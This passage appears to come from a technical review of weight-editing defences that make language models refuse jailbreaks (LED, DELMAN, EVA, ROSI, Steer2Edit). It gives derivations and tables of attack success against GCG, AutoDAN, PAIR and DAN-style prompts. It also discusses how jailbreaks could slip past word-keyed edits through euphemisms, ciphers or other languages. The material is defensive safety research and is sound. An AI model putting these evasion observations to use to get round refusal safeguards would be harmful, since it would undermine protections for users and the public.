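| 2 to 6 and 13 to 15 | 8.1% | 11.2% | 13.4% | 13.1% | 7.08 |
| 2 to 6 and 26 to 28 | 13.4% | 24.6% | 26.7% | 32.7% | 6.78 |

Training layer 4 alone reduced PAIR's success to 12.3%, training layer 13 alone reduced it to 19.0%, and training layer 26 alone hardly reduced it. Training layer 13 also worked nearly as well as training layer 4 against GPTFuzzer and DeepInception, and gave a higher MT-Bench score. The researchers take the difference between layers 4 and 26 as confirmation that early layers are crucial, but layer 13 is a middle layer that doesn't count as a safety layer by their own test. They added middle layers because these had played little part in refusal.

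The large gap is therefore between layer 26 and the other two. This gap could arise even if no layer specialises in safety. A change at layer 4 or 13 passes through many more attention and MLP blocks, so a small difference can grow and spread to other tokens before the model begins its answer. A change at layer 26 has only a few layers left to take effect, and earlier layers may have already determined that the model will comply. Three single layers are also too few to show where the benefit begins to fade.

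Some of the paper's own evidence weakens the case that the model recognises harm in layers 2 to 6. Zhao and colleagues took 50 jailbreak prompts made with GCG and AutoDAN and changed a few words at a time to produce plain harmful and harmless versions of each. The activations for all three versions were very similar in layers 0 to 10. The activations for the harmless versions began to differ from the other two at about layer 11, and those for the jailbreaks differed from those for the plain harmful versions only in the late layers.

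The high similarity doesn't rule out some recognition of harm before layer 11, because it can hide a small but important difference. But it fits better with the idea that early layers prepare information that later layers use to recognize harm. Removing the early layers could then stop a refusal by depriving the later ones of that information. The high similarity also fits the evidence from other models that many jailbreaks leave the recognition of harm intact and interfere with what follows from it.

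A layer's importance doesn't always predict how suitable it is for editing, and this finding is not specific to refusal. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) cites earlier work on facts, which found that the layer where tracing locates a fact isn't the best one to edit. Only a training test, not a removal test, gives direct evidence about where to put a defence.

Other research supports LED's finding that late layers are a poor choice, but doesn't single out layers 2 to 6. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, developed a defence that keeps activations within a safe range while the model runs. They chose the layers by automatic search and found that the low and middle ones had the greatest effect. *EVA* (2026), a later editing method, worked best at layers 8 and 9 in newer models. *SoK* (2025), a survey of language model security, gives layers 2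 to 6 as the typical range, but it repeats LED's finding, so it adds no independent support.

Training more layers could reduce attack success further, but the results depended on which layers were trained. Training layers 2 to 9 gave the lowest attack success against PAIR, AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer, but the MT-Bench score fell to 6.64. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop to the model becoming too sensitive to harmless queries that resemble harmful ones. Replacing layers 7 to 9 with 13 to 15 recovered most of the lost score but reduced protection by a few percentage points. Using layers 26 to 28 instead gave worse results on every measure, and the model resisted the three attacks less well than when only layer 4 was trained.

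### Unlearning the affirmative opening

A successful jailbreak often makes the model begin with an affirmative word such as "Sure", and the harmful answer follows. *Layer-Level Self-Exposure and Patch* (Ouyang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) presents Layer-AdvPatcher, a method meant to weaken this tendency in the layers most responsible for it. The method first finds the layers that tend to produce affirmative words when the model receives a harmful prompt. It then makes those layers more prone to harmful output, so that the model generates a varied set of harmful answers. Finally, it trains the original layers to unlearn those answers.

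Layer-AdvPatcher trains the model away from harmful answers, rather than towards refusals as LED does. This could cover weaknesses that a fixed set of refusals misses, but it gives the model less guidance about what to write instead. A model that has unlearned "Sure" may start with another word and still comply, or it may write something that is neither a useful answer nor a refusal.

The results on Mistral-7B were mixed at best. A judge rated the patched model's answers less harmful, but attack success rose from 41.35% to 58.65% for GCG and from 62.50% to 75.00% for PAIR. This could happen if attack success mainly measures whether the model declined, because an evasive or confused answer would then count as a successful attack even though it contained little harm. On Llama-2 7B, the changes were small or inconsistent.

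The method may therefore have made some answers less dangerous, but it did not make Mistral refuse more reliably. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that defences that add instructions to the prompt did better.

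## Can a computed edit link harmful requests to refusals?

DELMAN, a direct editing method from 2025, calculates a weight change that links harmful words to a refusal. In its developers' tests on two models from 2023, the average attack success rate fell from 82.1% to 6.7% on Vicuna-7B and from 23.2% to 0.1% on Llama-2-7B. But the edit responds to particular words, and the developers did not test it on jailbreaks written to avoid those words.

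### Turning a harmful word into a key and a value

Wang and colleagues start with 200 harmful requests from HarmBench. For each request, GPT-4 picks the word or phrase most responsible for the harm, such as "bomb", and writes five sentences that contain it. The researchers then run these sentences through the model being edited and record the input to the second matrix of an MLP block at the harmful word. The average of the five inputs is the key, $k$.

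Averaging makes the key depend less on any one context. However, the researchers told GPT-4 to avoid harmful content in the sentences, so the key represents the word as it appears in harmless text, not an intention to misuse it.

The next step is to find a value that leads to a refusal. The researchers freeze the weights, replace the block's output at the harmful word with a trial vector $v$, and adjust $v$ by gradient descent for 25 steps:

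$$v^* = \arg\min_v \Big[ -\log P_v(y_{\text{safe}} \mid q) + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(P_v(\cdot \mid q_u) \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid q_u)\big) \Big]$$

Here $q$ is the harmful request, $y_{\text{safe}}$ is the reply "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that", and $q_u$ is a neutral question such as "What is a bomb?". $P$ is the original model's probabilities, and $P_v$ is its probabilities with $v$ in place. The first term falls as the refusal becomes more probable. The second term is the same kind of penalty DINM uses, and it grows if $v$ changes the answer to the neutral question. Its weight, $\lambda$, is 0.0625.

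The edited block will return much the same value for "bomb" in both prompts, because the word is the same. The later layers have to combine that value with the rest of the prompt so that the model refuses only the harmful request. The penalty encourages this for one form of question, so it doesn't directly protect other harmless uses of the word, such as asking how bomb disposal teams train.

### Deriving the weight change

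The researchers then need a matrix that maps each harmful word's key to its value without disturbing everything else the block does. They compute it with the formula that Meng and colleagues derived for MEMIT.

Let $W$ be the original matrix. Put the keys that it already handles side by side as the columns of a matrix $K_0$, and their values as the columns of $V_0$. The derivation assumes that pretraining has made $W$ the best least-squares fit to these pairs, which means that

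$$W K_0 K_0^T = V_0 K_0^T$$

Let $K$ and $V$ hold the new keys and values in the same way. The edited matrix $W'$ should make the total squared error over old and new pairs as small as possible:

$$\min_{W'} \; \lVert W' K_0 - V_0 \rVert^2 + \lVert W' K - V \rVert^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$W'(K_0 K_0^T + K K^T) = V_0 K_0^T + V K^T$$

Now write $C$ for $K_0 K_0^T$ and $W + \Delta$ for $W'$. Subtracting the first equation from this one removes the old values, which nobody knows:

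$$\Delta\,(C + K K^T) = V K^T - W K K^T = (V - W K) K^T$$

The difference $R = V - WK$ is the residual, the gap between the values that the editor wants and those that the original matrix returns. Multiplying both sides by the inverse of $C + KK^T$ gives the update:

$$W' = W + R K^T (C + K K^T)^{-1}$$

The old keys are also unknown, but the formula needs only $C$, which summarises how often and how strongly ordinary text uses each direction of the key space. Wang and colleagues estimate it by averaging $kk^T$ over Wikipedia text and multiplying by 15,000, a typical setting for MEMIT. A larger multiplier better preserves the old associations but weakens the new ones.

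DELMAN updates layers 7 and 8. It computes the desired values for layer 8 and gives layer 7 half of the residual, so that neither matrix has to change as much as it would if it were edited alone.

### An example with two numbers

Suppose that $W$ is the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged. We want the key (1, 0) to return (0, 1), which will stand for refusal. The residual is

$$R = (0, 1) - (1, 0) = (-1, 1)$$

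If $C$ is also the identity, the formula gives

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

For the key (1, 0), the edited matrix returns (0.5, 0.5), halfway between the old value and the new one. If $C$ is a tenth of the identity, the old associations count for less and the output is about (0.09, 0.91). In both cases, the matrix still returns (0, 1) for the key (0, 1), because that key is orthogonal to the edited one.

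For a single key, the output moves a fraction $s/(1+s)$ of the way to its target, where $s = k^T C^{-1} k$. In the two cases above, $s$ is 1 and 10, so the fractions are 1/2 and 10/11. The fraction approaches 1 as $s$ grows but never reaches it. Wang and colleagues require $W'k^* = v^*$ exactly in their statement of the problem, but their formula is a compromise that doesn't meet this requirement. *EVA*, the same group's 2026 extension of DELMAN, describes the exact equality as an ideal.

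The shortfall may not matter much, since a value that is 91% of the way to its target may still produce a refusal. But it will be larger for some words. If ordinary text often uses the direction (1, 0), so that the first entry of $C$ is 10, the same edit moves the output only 9% of the way. The formula therefore limits changes to common patterns, which also weakens the edit for any harmful word whose key resembles them.

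The edit also changes the values returned for keys that partly overlap with the edited one. With $C$ equal to the identity, the key (1, 1) now returns (0.5, 1.5) instead of (1, 1). This could help the edit generalise to related harmful words, but it could also make harmless words with similar keys trigger refusals.

### Three attacks on four sets of requests

Wang and colleagues tested the edited models on the 200 HarmBench requests that had supplied the harmful words and on 100 requests from each of three other sets. They applied GCG suffixes, AutoDAN and PAIR rewriting to each request.

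| Attack success, before → after DELMAN | HarmBench | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, GCG | 92% → 11% | 89% → 2% | 89% → 17% | 94% → 1% |
| Vicuna-7B, AutoDAN | 69% → 4% | 78% → 2% | 73% → 8% | 83% → 5% |
| Vicuna-7B, PAIR | 80% → 10% | 75% → 5% | 77% → 11% | 86% → 5% |
| Llama-2-7B, GCG | 42% → 0% | 39% → 0% | 46% → 0% | 45% → 1% |
| Llama-2-7B, AutoDAN | 23% → 0% | 19% → 0% | 27% → 0% | 30% → 0% |
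| Llama-2-7B, PAIR | 2% → 0% | 1% → 0% | 4% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

The edit generalises beyond the requests used to make it. On Vicuna, GCG attacks succeeded more often on HarmBench than on AdvBench or MaliciousInstruct, even though the edit covered words from every HarmBench request. Words missing from the edit therefore can't explain all the remaining failures.

The edit may do so well against suffixes because it relies on the key at the harmful word, which a suffix can't change. In these models, attention carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones, and a suffix comes after the word. The edited matrix therefore returns the same value at that word with or without the suffix, though the suffix can still affect how later tokens use that value. Text placed before the word, or a rewritten request, can change the key.

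Wang and colleagues also compared DELMAN with their own reimplementation of LED. With LED, attacks succeeded on average 8.8% of the time on Vicuna and 2.6% on Llama-2. They conclude that LED struggles on unseen datasets, but for Vicuna this rests largely on one result, a 34% success rate for GCG on JailbreakBench. LED did slightly better than DELMAN against PAIR on Vicuna, where the attack's average success rate across the four datasets was 5% with LED and 8% with DELMAN.

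DELMAN's advantage over LED was larger in usefulness. Vicuna's MT-Bench score rose from 6.77 to 6.84 after the DELMAN edit but fell to 3.70 after LED. Llama-2's score fell from 6.89 to 6.31 with DELMAN and to 5.80 with LED. LED's developers had reported a drop of only 0.07 for Llama-2, so the reimplementation may have reduced usefulness more than the original did.

The researchers also ran seven other tests, including question answering, summarising and school mathematics, and DELMAN's results stayed close to the original scores on most of them. None of these tests focuses on harmless requests that contain alarming words, which is the most important omission because such words trigger the edit.

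### Does the edit need harmful words?

As a control, Wang and colleagues built the same edit for Llama-2 from the third-to-last word of each request, whether or not that word was harmful. GCG's success rate stayed between 1% and 3% on all four sets, almost as low as with the harmful words, but the MT-Bench score fell to 5.09.

The researchers point out that ordinary words occur in all kinds of prompts, so linking them to refusals affects the whole model, which is a good reason to choose harmful words instead. But the control also shows that a very low attack success rate isn't evidence that an edit depends on anything related to harm, because making the model refuse in response to ordinary words lowers the rate nearly as much.

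A later experiment in *EVA* supports the same conclusion. The group replaced GPT-4o, which had chosen the harmful words, with Llama-2-7B, which chose only 54.5% of the same words. Average GCG success on the edited Llama-2 rose only from 0.25% to 1.75%, but its MT-Bench score fell from 6.31 to 5.39. At least in this model, the choice of words mainly affects how much the edit lowers the quality of the model's answers. Llama-2 refuses very readily even before editing, so Vicuna would have been a harder test in both experiments.

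### Editing one category at a time

HarmBench divides its requests into six categories, such as cybercrime, harassment and misinformation. Wang and colleagues made a separate edit for each category and tested each edit on all six. An edit often protected Llama-2 against requests from other categories too. For instance, an edit built from chemical and biological requests reduced attack success for misinformation and general harm.

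To explain this, the researchers projected the keys onto two dimensions and found that keys from different categories and datasets overlapped substantially. They conclude that requests with malicious intent have similar representations. But the keys come from single words in innocent sentences. Comparing them with keys from harmless nouns, such as "cake" or "bicycle", would show whether the overlap is related to harm.

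Some of the transfer may also have a simpler explanation. Every value in the edit encourages the same refusal sentence, so even if a new word's key overlaps only slightly with each edited key, the small contributions could add up to a refusal.

The group next tested whether later edits undo earlier ones. They edited Llama-2 four times in a row, using one category from each of the four datasets. Attack success on HarmBench fell with every edit, and the categories edited earlier remained protected. In two such sequences, GCG's final success rates were between 0% and 10% on the four datasets, and the MT-Bench scores were 6.35 and 6.64. The single large edit gave better protection, with a slightly lower MT-Bench score of 6.31.

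Four edits are very few. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* found steady damage to neighbouring facts in a test that used a sample of 2,000. Refusal edits may conflict less because they all have the same target output. The greater risk is that each edit makes the model slightly more likely to refuse any other request. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that long sequences of edits need more study.

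### From text to images

*EVA* extends DELMAN to models that accept images. Its text version uses the same update formula as DELMAN and has the same attack success rates for Vicuna and Llama-2. The paper also tests three more text models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, both from 2024.

It also tests adaptive attacks. The main tests used attack prompts made for the unedited models. For this test, the researchers ran GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR again on the edited models, with the same settings. The table gives averages over the four sets of requests and the three attacks.

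| Model | Unedited | Edited, original attacks | Edited, adaptive attacks | MT-Bench, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 82.1% | 6.8% | 11.2% | 6.77 → 6.84 |
| Llama-2-7B | 23.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 6.89 → 6.31 |
| Mistral-7B | 86.3% | 8.9% | 12.2% | 7.93 → 7.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.4% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 7.79 → 7.44 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.4% | 1.2% | 11.3% | 8.82 → 8.48 |

Most of the protection survived the adaptive test, but the attack success rate on Qwen2.5 was about nine times higher than the original attacks had suggested. Some attacks also succeeded more often than the averages suggest. For example, AutoDAN succeeded on 28% of the MaliciousInstruct requests against the edited Mistral.

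The group compared the single stock refusal with detailed refusals written for each request. On Llama-3.1-8B, the stock refusal reduced GCG's average success from 54.5% to 0.75%, while the detailed refusals reduced it only to 21.25%. A small change to a few matrices can apparently teach the model one reply much more easily than many. However, the stock refusal doesn't explain anything to the user.

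Images are harder because a harmful request may appear as a picture, as written text inside a picture, or as a combination of the two. The model turns an image into many tokens, and *EVA* selects the one that receives the most attention from the harmful word in the accompanying text. It then computes a key and a value for that token as it would for a word. It changes weights only in the language part of the model.

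The researchers tested this on LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B. The attacks included harmful instructions written out as images, harmful scenes paired with innocent text, and images with optimised noise. On one set of attacks that combined pictures with written text, the success rate against Qwen2.5-VL fell from 51% to 22% when they edited only the keys for words, and to 0% when they also edited the image keys. For LLaVA, the rates were 37%, 33% and 13%, so most of its drop came from editing the image keys.

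Choosing the right image token to edit is essential. Editing a random token also reduced attack success against Qwen2.5-VL to 0%, but it lowered the model's score on MM-Vet-v2, a test of general ability with images, from 56.9 to 10.4. Editing the token chosen by attention lowered it only to 55.5. Editing more tokens also reduced scores, with InternVL falling from 69.3 with one edited token to 45.4 with two and 19.7 with three.

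### What if a jailbreak avoids the harmful words?

A person can ask for something dangerous without using any of the words GPT-4 would pick out. They can use a euphemism, a cipher or another language, or describe an object without naming it.

*EVA* bases its defence on the assumption that every attack refers to a harmful concept, openly or implicitly, and that the model represents the concept in much the same way however the attacker disguises it. If so, a description of a bomb should produce a key close to the one for "bomb", but the researchers didn't measure the keys that disguised requests produce.

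In the two-number example, suppose that "bomb" has the key (1, 0) and a euphemism for it has the key (0.2, 1). With $C$ equal to the identity, the edited matrix returns (0.1, 1.1) for the euphemism instead of the original (0.2, 1). The edit barely changes this output, so the model will probably treat a request that uses the euphemism as it did before.

The PAIR results provide some indirect evidence, because PAIR rewrites requests and can remove their original wording. It still succeeded on 5% to 11% of requests against the edited Vicuna, down from at least 75%. The drop is encouraging, but PAIR doesn't set out to avoid harmful words, and Wang and colleagues don't report how many of its prompts kept them. The adaptive attacks don't settle the question either, because GCG changes only the suffix and leaves any harmful words in the request, even when it runs against the edited model.

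The closest test in either paper concerns images. The researchers built one edit for InternVL from harmful pictures without writing, and another from images that contained only writing. The picture edit lowered the success rate of picture attacks from 14% to 3%, and of writing attacks from 48% to 36%. The writing edit lowered the success rate of writing attacks to 2% but left picture attacks at 13%. Each edit therefore gave limited protection against the other form of a harmful concept. The same could happen with a harmful word and its euphemism, although two pieces of text probably have more in common inside the model than a picture and a piece of writing.

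Another reason for doubt is that the edit is made at layers 7 and 8, while Zhao and colleagues found that activations hardly distinguish harmful from harmless versions of a prompt before about layer 11. At layers 7 and 8, the activations may represent a single word but not yet the fact that a whole paragraph is a dangerous request, so an edit there can respond to vocabulary more easily than to meaning.

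### Three methods, three locations

DINM, LED and DELMAN all made Llama-2-7B more resistant to jailbreaks in their developers' tests, but they change different parts of it.

| Method | Layers changed in Llama-2-7B | How the developers chose them |
|---|---|---|
| DINM | One layer for each example | Largest distance between activations for a safe and an unsafe answer |
| LED | 4 to 6 and 13 to 15 | Removing layers to find the early ones, with middle layers added |
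| DELMAN | 7 and 8 | Earlier research on editing facts |

DINM's distance rule probably often picks a late layer. LED and DELMAN edit no layers in common. DELMAN's developers adopted their choice of layers from MEMIT, whose experiments concerned facts in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, so the choice wasn't based on any test of refusal.

One possible conclusion is that the layer hardly matters, but experiments with DINM show that it can matter a great deal. Wang, Zhang and colleagues compared their chosen layer with a randomly selected one. The average rate of safe answers, including those to the attack used for the edit, was as follows:

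| | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety sentence alone | 64.75% | 71.64% |
| Sentence and edit to a random layer | 80.26% | 67.88% |
| Edit to the chosen layer, no sentence | 81.74% | 80.33% |
| Sentence and edit to the chosen layer | 88.59% | 96.55% |

On Llama-2, editing a random layer improved on the safety sentence alone by about two thirds as much as editing the chosen layer did. On Mistral, editing a random layer did worse than making no edit. DINM's edit works without the appended sentence, but the two work better together, especially on Mistral.

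Some layers are better to edit than others, but the best layer isn't necessarily the one where the behaviour normally takes place. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this for facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. For 652 facts that GPT-J knew, they measured how much each layer contributed to recalling the fact, using the noise-and-restore method behind ROME. They then used ROME to change each fact at different layers and measured how well each edit worked.

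The strength of a layer's tracing effect had almost no relationship to how well editing that layer worked. The two should be positively related if a fact is easiest to change where the model stores it. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation was slightly negative, at -0.13. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

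ROME scored over 96% at every layer tested except the last, so the effect of layer choice must come largely from avoiding the end of the network. LED similarly had poor results with late layers on Mistral-7B.

Hase and colleagues also tried tasks that seem closer to what tracing measures, including erasing a fact and strengthening one the model already knew, but tracing still explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. They write that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so. They suggest that the model builds up information over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what others contribute.

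The same could be true of refusal. A layer that the model doesn't normally use to refuse might still add enough information to cause a refusal, which would explain how three methods can succeed in different places. Their success would then be weak evidence of where refusal normally arises. However, Hase and colleagues studied only short factual prompts in GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, and they warn against applying their conclusions too widely.

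A more direct way to choose a layer is to edit each candidate and measure the results. *EVA* did this for two models that accept images, measuring both attack success and general ability. Of layers 4 to 28 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, layer 8 worked best, and of layers 4 to 36 in InternVL3.5-8B, layer 9 did. Both match the layers recommended for editing facts in the underlying language models. This supports DELMAN's decision to borrow its layers from research on editing facts, but the result applies to edits keyed to particular words or image tokens. An edit keyed to the meaning of a whole request might work better in later layers, where the model has had more chance to combine the words.

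## Can the refusal direction itself be strengthened in the weights?

DELMAN links particular words to a refusal. A developer could instead strengthen the refusal direction, so that any refusal signal a request already produces has more effect. ROSI (2025) and Steer2Edit (2026) do this by calculating a weight change from a steering vector. Both made open models refuse more jailbreak prompts, but ROSI left some models vulnerable to a large share of attacks, and Steer2Edit often lowered scores on tests of general ability.

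### From steering to a weight edit

Activation steering adds the same vector to the activations whatever the prompt is. A weight edit behaves differently, because a matrix multiplies its input. Let $W$ be a matrix that writes to the residual stream, $r$ the refusal direction scaled to length 1, and $u$ some pattern in the input. Adding the rank-one term $a\,r u^T$ to the matrix gives

$$(W + a\,r u^T)\,x = Wx + a\,(u \cdot x)\,r$$

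The block now produces its usual output plus an amount of $r$ that depends on the strength $a$ and on how well the input $x$ matches $u$. If $x$ and $u$ don't match at all, $u \cdot x$ is zero and the output stays the same, whereas steering would add the vector anyway.

The choice of $u$ therefore matters. One option is $u = W^T r$, which makes $u \cdot x$ equal to $r \cdot (Wx)$, the amount of the refusal direction already in the block's output. The edit then multiplies this amount by $1 + a$ and leaves the rest of the output unchanged. For example, if a block's output is (1, 4) and the first number is the refusal component, setting $a = 2$ changes the output to (3, 4). An output of (0, 4) stays the same because its refusal component is zero.

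### The limits of amplification

Suppose a model refuses whenever its refusal signal reaches 2. The table compares an edit that triples the signal with steering that adds 1.6 to it.

| Invented request | Original signal | Tripled | With 1.6 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 4 | 12 | 5.6 |
| Jailbroken request | 1 | 3 | 2.6 |
| Harmless but alarming request | 0.8 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Request with a stronger jailbreak | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
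| Ordinary harmless request | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.7 |

Without either change, the model refuses only the plain harmful request. Tripling the signal makes it also refuse the first jailbreak, but it then refuses the harmless request that sounds alarming, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. The stronger jailbreak still works because it leaves too little signal to amplify. Adding 1.6 to the signal stops both jailbreaks but nearly makes the model refuse the ordinary request.

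Choosing the multiplier more carefully solves only part of the problem. Multiplying by 2.2 would raise the refusal signal to 2.2 for the first jailbreak and 1.76 for the alarming request, so the model would refuse the jailbreak and answer the request. But no multiplier can make the model refuse the stronger jailbreak and answer the alarming request, because the signal is weaker for that jailbreak than for the request. Adding a fixed amount to the signal has the same limitation. To separate these two requests, an edit has to use information other than the total strength of the refusal signal.

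### Injecting the direction throughout the model

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, proposed Rank-One Safety Injection, or ROSI. They start with a difference-in-means from 50 pairs of harmful and harmless requests. They choose the layer by a test similar to Arditi and colleagues' and scale its vector to length 1 to get $\hat{s}$. Then they change every matrix that writes to the residual stream:

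$$W' = W + \alpha\,\hat{s}\,\bar{w}^T$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength and $\bar{w}$ is the average of the rows of $W$. ROSI involves no training.

Multiplying $\bar{w}$ by the input gives the average of all the numbers in the block's output. This average doesn't measure how much of the safety direction is present, although the paper describes the edit as amplifying that direction. Suppose one prompt produces the output (1, 3) and another produces (1, -3), where the first number is again refusal. The averages are 2 and -1. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the edit adds 1 to the first prompt's refusal signal and subtracts 0.5 from the second's, although both signals started at 1.

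In a real model, the average covers thousands of numbers and the edit affects many matrices, so these differences may largely cancel out. Abu Shairah and colleagues intend the edit to give a small, consistent push on an average input, which makes ROSI more like steering with variable strength than like tripling the signal.

They tested it on nine chat models from 2023 and 2024 with 0.5 to 14 billion weights. The plain harmful requests came from CatQA, a set of 550 instructions in 11 categories, and the jailbreaks came from existing collections. The table gives results for five of the models, with attack success rates in the last three columns.

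| Before → after ROSI | Plain requests refused | DAN (role play) | WildGuardTest, adversarial | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 99.8% → 100.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 2.1% → 0.0% | 3.5% → 0.1% |
| Yi-6B | 81.3% → 99.5% | 52.0% → 15.3% | 39.2% → 22.0% | 89.4% → 44.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% → 99.1% | 0.3% → 0.0% | 2.7% → 0.0% | 14.8% → 1.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.8% → 100.0% | 40.3% → 11.7% | 36.2% → 7.7% | 90.7% → 36.7% |
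| Qwen2.5-14B | 98.9% → 100.0% | 32.3% → 5.0% | 24.0% → 11.0% | 81.2% → 43.9% |

After the edit, both Qwen models refused every plain harmful request, but more than a third of the WildJailbreak prompts still worked on them. We would expect this if the strongest jailbreaks leave so little refusal signal that a moderate increase can't make up for it. The ROSI paper recommends the method as an addition to other defences, not as a complete defence.

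ROSI had little effect on general ability. Most models' average score on six standard tests changed by less than half a point, though Qwen2.5-0.5B dropped from 67.6% to 63.2% on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions. All nine models improved on TruthfulQA, where erasing the direction had lowered every model's score. This fits the idea that the direction also represents a more general caution.

The edited models still answered most harmless requests. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, did worst, answering 91.4% of them, down from 98.6%. But these requests were 512 everyday instructions from Alpaca, similar to the last row of the invented table. The results are therefore weak evidence about harmless requests that sound alarming, which are the ones an edit like this is most likely to affect.

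### How much does the choice of vector matter?

ROSI worked with little data. A vector from a single pair of requests raised Qwen2.5-3B's refusals on CatQA from 89.8% to 99.1%, almost as high as the 99.5% from 50 pairs. Abu Shairah and colleagues take this as evidence that the safety direction is dominant in the model's activations. But the exact vector may not matter much, since many different vectors can induce refusal. The comparison measured only refusals of harmful requests, so a vector that also made the model refuse harmless requests would have scored just as well.

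Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B have residual streams of the same width, so the researchers could put one model's vector into the other. WildJailbreak attacks on the 14B model succeeded 34.5% of the time with the 32B model's vector, compared with 43.9% with its own. This is odd because separately trained models don't normally share a coordinate system, though these two may have more in common because they belong to the same family. A control with random vectors would help show whether the transferred vector carried any information about safety.

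The choice of layers also seems fairly flexible. In Yi-6B and Qwen2.5-3B, editing only the layer that supplied the vector helped a little. Refusals increased as the researchers widened the edit around that layer, and levelled off when it covered 30 to 40% of the layers. Editing randomly chosen layers gave a similar trend on average, though results varied widely between selections. The researchers infer that only some layers contribute to safety. But if random layers work about as well on average, the total size of the edit may matter more than its location.

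The language of the requests mattered more in Yi-6B, which originally refused only 34.6% of the harmful requests in Arabic. An English vector raised this to 77.8%, but an Arabic one raised it only to 50.9%, even though the Arabic vector made the model refuse every harmful request in English. A language in which the model seldom refuses may be a poor source for a refusal vector, as with Bashkir.

### Models with refusal trained out

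Abu Shairah and colleagues also tried to restore refusal in four Dolphin models, whose developers had fine-tuned them to ignore safety. Because these models often answered harmful requests as well as harmless ones, the usual difference-in-means vector captured little refusal. The researchers therefore computed the vector with a system prompt telling the model to decline harmful requests, then removed the prompt before testing the edited model.

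| Dolphin 3.0 model based on | Plain harmful requests refused, before | After ROSI | After ROSI, vector computed without the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23.5% | 46.0% | 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 50.0% | 86.0% | 33.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.8% | 100.0% | 88.9% |
| Mistral-24B | 64.4% | 92.0% | 47.8% |

Without the system prompt, three of the four models refused less often than before the edit. The researchers conclude that uncensored models keep a latent safety direction. The experiment more directly shows that the models could still refuse when told to, and that an edit can make this behaviour partly permanent. Three of the models produced the useful vector while following an instruction, so it may not be a remnant of their original safety training.

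The 8B Llama model was described as fully realigned because it refused all the plain requests, but its resistance to jailbreaks improved far less. DAN prompts still succeeded 82.3% of the time, down from 90.3%, and WildJailbreak prompts 82.8%, down from 94.0%. The 3B Qwen model refused fewer plain requests, but DAN's success rate against it fell much further, from 90.3% to 44.0%. Refusal of plain requests is therefore a poor guide to how an edited model will handle jailbreaks.

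The order of editing and training can also matter. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on Dolly, an ordinary instruction dataset, lowered its refusal rate on CatQA from 99.8% to 82.7%. Applying ROSI afterwards raised the rate only to 85.5%, but applying it before the same fine-tuning kept the rate at 98.6%. These results come from one model, tested with plain requests.

### Amplifying selected heads and neurons

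Steer2Edit gives each part of the model its own edit. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, compute two steering vectors for every layer, one for the attention block and one for the MLP block. Each is the block's average output while the model writes refusals to harmful requests, minus its average output while the model writes helpful answers to Alpaca questions. They then consider the output matrix of each attention head and the output weights of each MLP neuron separately. For component $i$, the edit is

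$$\Delta W_i = \lambda_i\, r_i\, k_i^T, \qquad k_i = \frac{W_i^T r_i}{\lVert W_i^T r_i \rVert}$$

where $r_i$ is the steering vector for that layer and block, scaled to length 1. Apart from its length, $k_i$ is the pattern $W^T r$ from the start of this section. The edit therefore multiplies the component's existing contribution to refusal by $1 + \lambda_i / \lVert W_i^T r_i \rVert$, which is true amplification. Sun and colleagues derive this pattern by requiring the added signal to vary from input to input in step with the component's own contribution.

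To set $\lambda_i$, they measure the cosine similarity $g_i$ between the steering vector and the component's output on an average input:

$$\lambda_i = \mathrm{sign}(g_i)\,\frac{\max(|g_i| - \rho\beta,\; 0)}{\rho\,(1 - \beta)}$$

Here $\rho$ limits the total size of the edit and $\beta$ controls how many components it leaves unchanged. With $\rho = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.8$, the cut-off is 0.16 and the divisor is 0.04. A head with a similarity of 0.2 gets a $\lambda$ of 1, so the edit strengthens its contribution. A head at 0.1 is below the cut-off, so the edit doesn't change it. A head at -0.18 normally works against refusal, and its $\lambda$ of -0.5 weakens that effect.

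Treating components separately could overcome the limitation in the invented example. Suppose the stronger jailbreak gets its entire signal of 0.5 from head A, while the alarming but harmless request gets 0.2 from head A and 0.6 from head B. Multiplying only head A's contribution by 5 raises the jailbreak's signal to 2.5 and the harmless request's to 1.6. The model now refuses the first and answers the second, which no single multiplier for both heads could achieve. However, Steer2Edit ranks heads by their average contribution to a vector built from plain harmful requests and ordinary questions, and doesn't search for heads that distinguish jailbreaks from alarming but harmless requests.

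### Trade-offs under two suffix attacks

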